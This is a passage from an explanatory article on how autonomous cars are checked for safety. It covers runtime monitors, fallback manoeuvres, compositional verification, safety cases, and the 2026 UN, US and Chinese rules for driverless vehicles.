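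The certificate doesn't depend on what an object is, so it avoids the kind of misclassification that contributed to Elaine Herzberg's death. For the same reason, the checker stops the car for a paper bag as readily as for a rock. It can also miss a tall, thin pole. It establishes only that the lane is clear now, and can't rule out that someone is about to step into it. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding rules such as those of RSS to deal with crossing traffic.

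Lane markings are harder to certify than physical obstacles because they are a convention. On recordings from cars using the driver-assistance software openpilot, a second checker caught several wrongly detected lanes. It also rejected correct ones when the paint had faded or other cars hid the lines. Each check took 0.18 seconds, during which a car at 65 miles per hour travels five metres.

Certified control also requires a planner that can output evidence for its decisions. An end-to-end network produces a path without selecting any evidence for it, so a developer would need another program to assemble the certificate.

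### Has the car left familiar conditions?

Every check relies on conditions that engineers assumed during design, and the car can monitor some of these too. It can check its position against a map of its operational design domain, and check the time and its speed against the permitted limits. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposes a "Supervisor" that monitors many features that contribute to safe operation. Jackson and colleagues mention another approach, which compares the current situation with the car's past tests and gives a warning when it differs too much from them.

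Recognising that a camera image is unlike the training data is harder, and even a good detector may give too many false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 1% of familiar ones. At ten images a second, it gives a false alarm about every ten seconds. If one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. The car could wait for five alarms in a row, but this takes half a second and removes fewer false alarms than one might expect, because errors tend to recur from one image to the next.

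An unfamiliar image isn't necessarily dangerous either. The network may handle a new kind of lorry correctly and misread an ordinary street. Leahy and colleagues point out that neither these detectors nor runtime monitors are designed to identify when the system's model has stopped matching the world. They want methods that can distinguish a car that has left its permitted conditions from one whose description of those conditions is wrong. When the vehicle on the way to Munich drove into a parking area, nothing unusual had happened on the road, but its description was wrong because the map was incomplete.

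Monitors also can't make up for a poor design. *IDDMBSE* (Baras, Damera and colleagues, 2026), a method for engineering autonomous robots, combines monitoring with proof and simulation because monitoring alone "cannot constrain the design".

### What the car should do next

When a check fails, the simplest fallback is to stop. Harold Thimbleby of Swansea University objects that a stationary car isn't always safe, for example on a motorway. Pek and Althoff allow engineers to require that the emergency manoeuvre ends in a dedicated area, such as a hard shoulder. But such an area has to be within reach, and a longer manoeuvre is harder to verify.

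Stopping also affects the people behind. When the car stays in its lane, the checker ignores the vehicles following it, since the law requires them to keep their distance. But other vehicles often run into Waymo's cars from behind, and a stopped car can block an ambulance or cause a collision between vehicles trying to get round it.

Engineers can prepare more than one response to a fault. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each driving behaviour, such as following a lane, has to supply an emergency path along with its normal one. The car can use these paths in several layers of fallback. Someone still has to decide which response each fault calls for.

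Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor detecting that the brakes no longer slow the car as quickly as they should. The car could then brake earlier, stop altogether, or drive only in less hazardous conditions. The monitor can't determine which of these is best, and Leahy and colleagues consider it difficult to identify and verify the right fallback.

The induction proof doesn't cover this moment, because the stored manoeuvre relied on the brakes' original strength. Until the car drops back to the longer following distance that weaker brakes require, it has no guaranteed way to avoid a collision. Engineers can prevent this by assuming the weaker brakes from the start, but then the car must leave the longer gap on every journey.

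## How are techniques chosen and combined into a case for safety?

Every way of checking a car leaves something unchecked, so developers have to decide which technique to use on which part, then combine very different kinds of results into one argument that a regulator can examine.

### Matching techniques to systems

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report published by Farrell and colleagues in June 2026, describes one way to choose techniques. A sub-group of participants rated several autonomous systems from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics. Four concern the surroundings: how open they are, how uncertain the designers are about them, how much change to expect, and how strict the regulation is. Three concern the complexity of the software, hardware and perception. The others are risk (the severity of a failure times its probability), how much control people have over the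 system, and how quickly they would have to take over.

The group also rated how much each system needs checking for safety, security against attack, liveness, fairness, and a broad class of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural properties. A system is passively safe if it is safe when it does nothing. A factory robot may be passively safe, but a car travelling at 65 miles per hour is not.

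Fully autonomous cars got high ratings for every class of property because they drive among people in a fairly open environment. A firefighting drone and a factory robot got much lower ratings. On the ten characteristics, the group rated all its systems 4 or 5 for risk and 2 or 3 for change. The group calls these ratings subjective. A 2 or 3 for change seems low for a robotaxi, since Waymo changed both its software and which roads it uses several times in 2026.

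To choose a technique, engineers would rate the techniques on the same scales as the system and look for one with a fitting profile. The group says that runtime verification suits a high-risk system because it can block dangerous manoeuvres, and that bounded model checking, which searches all runs up to a fixed length, might suit complex perception. The second suggestion is doubtful, because nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, and measuring error rates has so far worked better for large perception networks.

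A car's profile also doesn't show which techniques to choose, because its ratings are high for every property. The method is more useful for the car's components, which differ much more from one another.

### Joining the components

If engineers check each component in a different way, they need a common language for the results. An assume-guarantee specification states what a component delivers, provided that its inputs meet certain conditions. Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues (2019), in *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics*, write it in this form for every input i and output o:

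assumption(i) → F guarantee(o)

One example is a planetary rover with four components: a vision system, a planner that proposes routes, an agent that picks one, and an interface to the motors. The components fit together if each one's guarantee implies the next one's assumption. Engineers can then test the vision system and model-check the agent without expressing both in the same formal language.

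The agent's specification assumes that every proposed route contains the goal, and guarantees that the agent picks a route shorter than all the others. If the planner finds no route, the assumption still holds, because no route lacks the goal, but the agent has nothing to pick. If two routes tie for shortest, neither is shorter than all the others, so the agent cannot meet the guarantee. Engineers have to find such gaps before they check the components, because even a perfect check against a faulty specification proves little.

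The operator F ("eventually") is also too weak for a car. A planner that brakes too late still satisfies it, so a car's guarantees need deadlines.

Researchers have carried out parts of this programme. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) discusses a rover that must never run out of battery. No single component can ensure this, so each has its own contract, and a model checker shows that the contracts together imply the requirement. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) uses four tools on a simulated Mars rover. One checks the agent's decisions, another checks how the agent responds to its surroundings, a third checks the messages between components, and the fourth generates runtime monitors. The paper leaves linking the four results in a single framework to future work.

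Farrell and colleagues expressed the combined result for the rover with four components as one number. They counted how many of three kinds of technique (testing, simulation and formal methods) engineers could use on each component. The planner and the agent scored three each, the motor interface two and the vision system one. The total is 9 out of 12, which they call a confidence of 75%. The score measures how many kinds of technique engineers could use, not how likely the rover is to work. It would still be 75% if the vision system failed its tests half the time, and it would fall only to 67% if those tests were removed.

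### Several methods on one component

The reason for counting techniques is sound, though. A proof usually covers a simplified model, while a test runs the real software in only a few cases, so each can expose mistakes that the other misses.

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) applies this idea to a robot that helps a person assemble a table. The robot should let go of a table leg only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip are right. The researchers used a probabilistic model checker, a simulator and physical experiments to estimate how often the handover succeeds. They compared the results from the model checker and the simulator first, because experiments with a real robot cost more.

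If the model checker gives a success rate of 95% and the simulator gives 80%, at least one of the two models must be wrong. The researchers can look for the cause, correct it and compare again. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both models may share a mistake. The study concentrated on people who knew the robot and wanted the handover to succeed, so even perfect agreement would be little evidence of how a handover would go with someone who is distracted.

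Physical tests can expose such a false agreement. For the robot arm meant to catch debris in orbit, Farrell and colleagues report that work on a physical testbed revealed gaps in requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

### A pedestrian crossing at night

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 miles per hour on a wet night. In the half second it takes to perceive and decide, it travels 6.7 metres. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another 22.5 metres. Engineers could therefore require the perception system to report people by the time the car is 30 metres away.

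The car must also brake for people who are about to cross. Without braking, a car 5 metres long needs 2.8 seconds to cover the 30 metres and clear a crossing 3 metres wide. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 4.3 metres in that time, so the report has to include everyone within 4.3 metres of the car's path. The table shows how engineers could divide the work:

| Component | Property | Technique | Kind of guarantee | Remaining assumption |
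|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Reports everyone in or within 4.3 metres of the car's path by a distance of 30 metres | Perception contract, met in 3,000 independent night scenes | Statistical: fewer than 1 miss in 1,000, at 95% confidence | The scenes represent the nights the car will meet |
| Prediction | Marks as "crossing" everyone who could reach the path before the car has passed | Reachability calculation | Proof for a model | Nobody moves faster than 1.5 metres per second |
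| Decision | Requests braking while it believes that someone is crossing | Model checking | Proof for every combination of beliefs | The beliefs are true |
| Onboard computer | Delivers the brake command within half a second | Timing tests on the real hardware | Measured limit | The computer is never busier than in the tests |
| Control | Stops the car within 22.5 metres | Theorem proving, with measured brakes | Proof for a model | Road and tyres allow 4 m/s² |
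| Onboard checker | Brakes if the planned path would leave no safe way out | Online verification | Proof for each accepted path | The sensors detect everyone, and everyone obeys the law |
| Whole car | Stops for virtual pedestrians and for dummies | Simulation and track tests | Failures found, or a statistical limit | The tests resemble real nights |

The five components from perception to control form a chain. If perception reports a person at 30 metres and the brake command arrives within half a second, at least 23.3 metres remain, and the car needs 22.5 to stop. The onboard checker and the tests of the whole car check the chain for mistakes.

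Perception is the weakest part of the chain. If all the other parts together failed once in a million encounters, the upper limit on the chain's failure rate would be 0.001001. Perception would contribute 0.001 of that, so making every other part perfect would hardly reduce it. If each car in a fleet of 4,000 met one such pedestrian a night, this evidence couldn't rule out an average of almost four misses a night. Some of those pedestrians would see the car and wait, but a developer can't rely on that.

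A second sensor helps only if it detects people the first one misses. If each sensor misses 1 person in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. But dark clothing may cause both to miss someone. If the second sensor misses a tenth of the people the first one misses, the joint rate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

Faults can also arise from how components interact. Uber's test car, for example, detected Elaine Herzberg but never classified her as a pedestrian. If the perception software is only required to report an "object" and the decision software brakes only for a "pedestrian", each can pass its own check and the car still won't stop. Farrell and colleagues consider it an open question how engineers can be sure that different techniques are verifying the same property.

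### The safety case

In a safety case, developers have to argue that the list of components is complete, that the parts fit together and that the remaining assumptions are reasonable. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for Dstl, the British defence research laboratory. Their method builds a case from claims about the system, evidence, and arguments that connect the evidence to the claims.

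The claim "the car is adequately safe at crossings" is too vague for any test to support, so the developer first replaces it with a more definite one, such as "the car stops for everyone who could reach its path". The developer then divides this claim into smaller claims about the components, until a proof or a set of test results can support each one directly.

Each step also needs a side claim to justify it. For the division into components, the side claim is that the smaller claims together imply the larger one. A reviewer who asks for evidence of this may notice that the smaller claims don't account for a dirty camera lens or a person in a wheelchair rolling downhill at more than 1.5 metres per second.

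UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around the safety case. It lists topics the case has to address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe particular tests or pass marks. Bloomfield and colleagues see it as part of a trend towards standards that set objectives and let companies choose how to meet them. This approach suits a field in which techniques change quickly, but two companies can follow the standard with evidence of very different strength.

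For learned components, researchers at the University of York published guidance called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. It divides the argument into six stages, which for the perception system at the crossing could look like this:

1. Scope: establish what the car relies on the network for, and in which conditions.
2. Requirements: turn this into something measurable, such as reporting people by a distance of 30 metres.
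3. Data: show that the images include unlit streets, rain and dark clothing.
4. Learning: justify the choice of network and how the developers trained it.
5. Verification: test the network on images that its developers didn't use.
6. Deployment: show that it still meets the requirements inside the car, with the car's own cameras and computer.

AMLAS requires the developer to justify the assumption behind the statistical limit, which is that the images represent the night conditions the car will drive in. It doesn't tighten the limit.

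### Cars that take instructions

Vision-language-action (VLA) models drive from camera images and can also follow spoken or written instructions. This creates a new kind of hazard, because a passenger might tell the car to reverse while a child is behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) offers two reusable patterns for this part of a safety case. One is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for arguing that it accepts safe ones.

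A developer needs both patterns because a car that ignores every instruction would satisfy the first claim but not the second. Yu and colleagues therefore extend the usual hazard analysis, which covers only what may go wrong, with "safe events" that describe what should happen after a harmless instruction. They divide both claims by situation, such as changing lanes, overtaking or reversing, because the same instruction can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another.

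The patterns were tried on SimLingo, a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator using a camera. The exercise shows how to organise the argument, but a real safety case would also need to establish how often the model obeys a dangerous instruction. That frequency again depends on perception, because the car can refuse to reverse over a child only if it has detected the child.

### A case written by the developer

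A developer writes a safety case to support a conclusion it has usually already reached. Engineers who expect to launch a car in the spring have more reason to look for evidence that it is ready than for evidence that it isn't. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the sources of doubt about a case, along with missing hazards and insufficient tests.

One proposal is to write doubts into the safety case as "defeaters". A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a recording in which the car overlooked a man in a black coat. An undercutting defeater only removes the support for a claim. If all 3,000 night scenes in a test came from brightly lit streets, the claim about perception might still be true, but the test no longer shows that it is. The developer has to answer each defeater with new evidence or weaken the claim.

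Engineers can sometimes put a number on the doubt. Suppose they are 95% confident that the network meets its limit if the scenes are representative, and think there is a 10% chance that the scenes aren't. If both figures are probabilities, their confidence in the claim should be about 85%. Bloomfield and colleagues consider such calculations a research topic, and expect that engineers will often have to judge in words whether a doubt still matters.

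A developer may also overlook the most damaging defeaters, or choose ones that are easy to answer. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore suggest a counter-case, an attempt to show that the claim is false. They also held workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates. Other researchers have used language models to find defeaters, according to Yu and colleagues. This takes little effort, but a model that helped write the case may overlook the same problems when reviewing it.

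These remedies work best when the critic is independent of the developer and can see the evidence. An outsider who reads only a published summary of a safety case can question its logic, but can't discover, for example, that every test street was brightly lit.

### The United Nations rules

Regulators are in a better position to demand the evidence. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 covers countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation covers countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles.

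GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises what the global text requires of a manufacturer:

- a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and handling risks
- virtual, track and road tests
- a safety case showing that the car can safely do all of the driving
- monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that auditors must examine the safety management system and that the manufacturer must show its simulators are credible. Cars must also record safety data. The draft regulation described in *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (Connected Automated Driving) requires the driving to be at least as good as that of a competent and careful human.

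The rules contain few pass marks. In March, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests. Formal proof isn't among the three required kinds of test, though a manufacturer could include one in its safety case. For the crossing at night, the authority would have to judge whether 3,000 scenes are enough and whether they are the right ones.

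Monitoring may reveal faults that the safety case missed. A new software release introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, so no argument about the previous version could have covered it. An audit of how the company tests its releases might have prevented the fault, and compulsory reporting might have revealed it sooner.

The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times, although UN News expected them to be in force within about a month. The global text doesn't bind carmakers directly. Each country that has signed the treaty should start the process of putting all or part of the text into national law, or explain in writing why it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

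### The United States and China

In the United States, several of the 2026 proposals concern equipment. NHTSA has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). Another proposal covers special lamps and unnecessary manual controls (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*). These changes would make driverless vehicles easier to build or recognise, but they don't involve testing how the vehicles drive.

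The government is also working on requirements for behaviour on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA plans to identify the driving skills a car needs and assess them with objective, practicable and repeatable tests. It scheduled a first request for public comment, which comes before any proposed rule, for October 2026. Until a rule exists, companies face differing state laws, and the main federal evidence about driving comes from crash reports and investigations after release. NHTSA has asked to extend crash reporting for three years in a shorter form, according to an agency notice.

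China is combining the two approaches. Its industry ministry said in June that the country's mandatory standard would build on the global text and set more detailed requirements for Level 3 cars, which may ask a human to take over, and Level 4 cars, which don't need a human within their operational design domain. The standard would also require makers to do more to train and inform users, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that the draft standard was complete and awaiting approval that month, and that it includes standardised test scenarios.

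| | Main evidence | Fixed tests of driving | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Safety case, audits, three kinds of test, monitoring in service | Few | Adopted in June 2026, to take effect in January 2027 |
| United States | Makers' own certification, crash reports | Planned | Request for comment scheduled for October 2026 |
| China | Based on the UN text, with more detailed requirements | Standardised scenarios | Awaiting approval in June 2026 |

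Fixed tests are easier to enforce than a safety case because anyone with the car and a track can repeat them. But a manufacturer can train the car to pass them. If the official test uses a dummy in a grey coat 30 metres away, passing it shows little about how the car will respond to a child in a dark raincoat. A safety case has to cover the child too, but its value depends on whether the authority has the staff and data to challenge it. If a rule requires both, as China's may, the tests can catch gross failures and the safety case has to address the rest.

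Regulators are still working out how to judge a safety case. Farrell and colleagues expect standard templates for evidence within 10 years and reusable patterns for safety cases in 10 to 20. In October 2026, the European Commission suggested amendments to the UN rules, including common provisions for audits and a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The topics for this second phase also include how to test whether a safety case is suitable.
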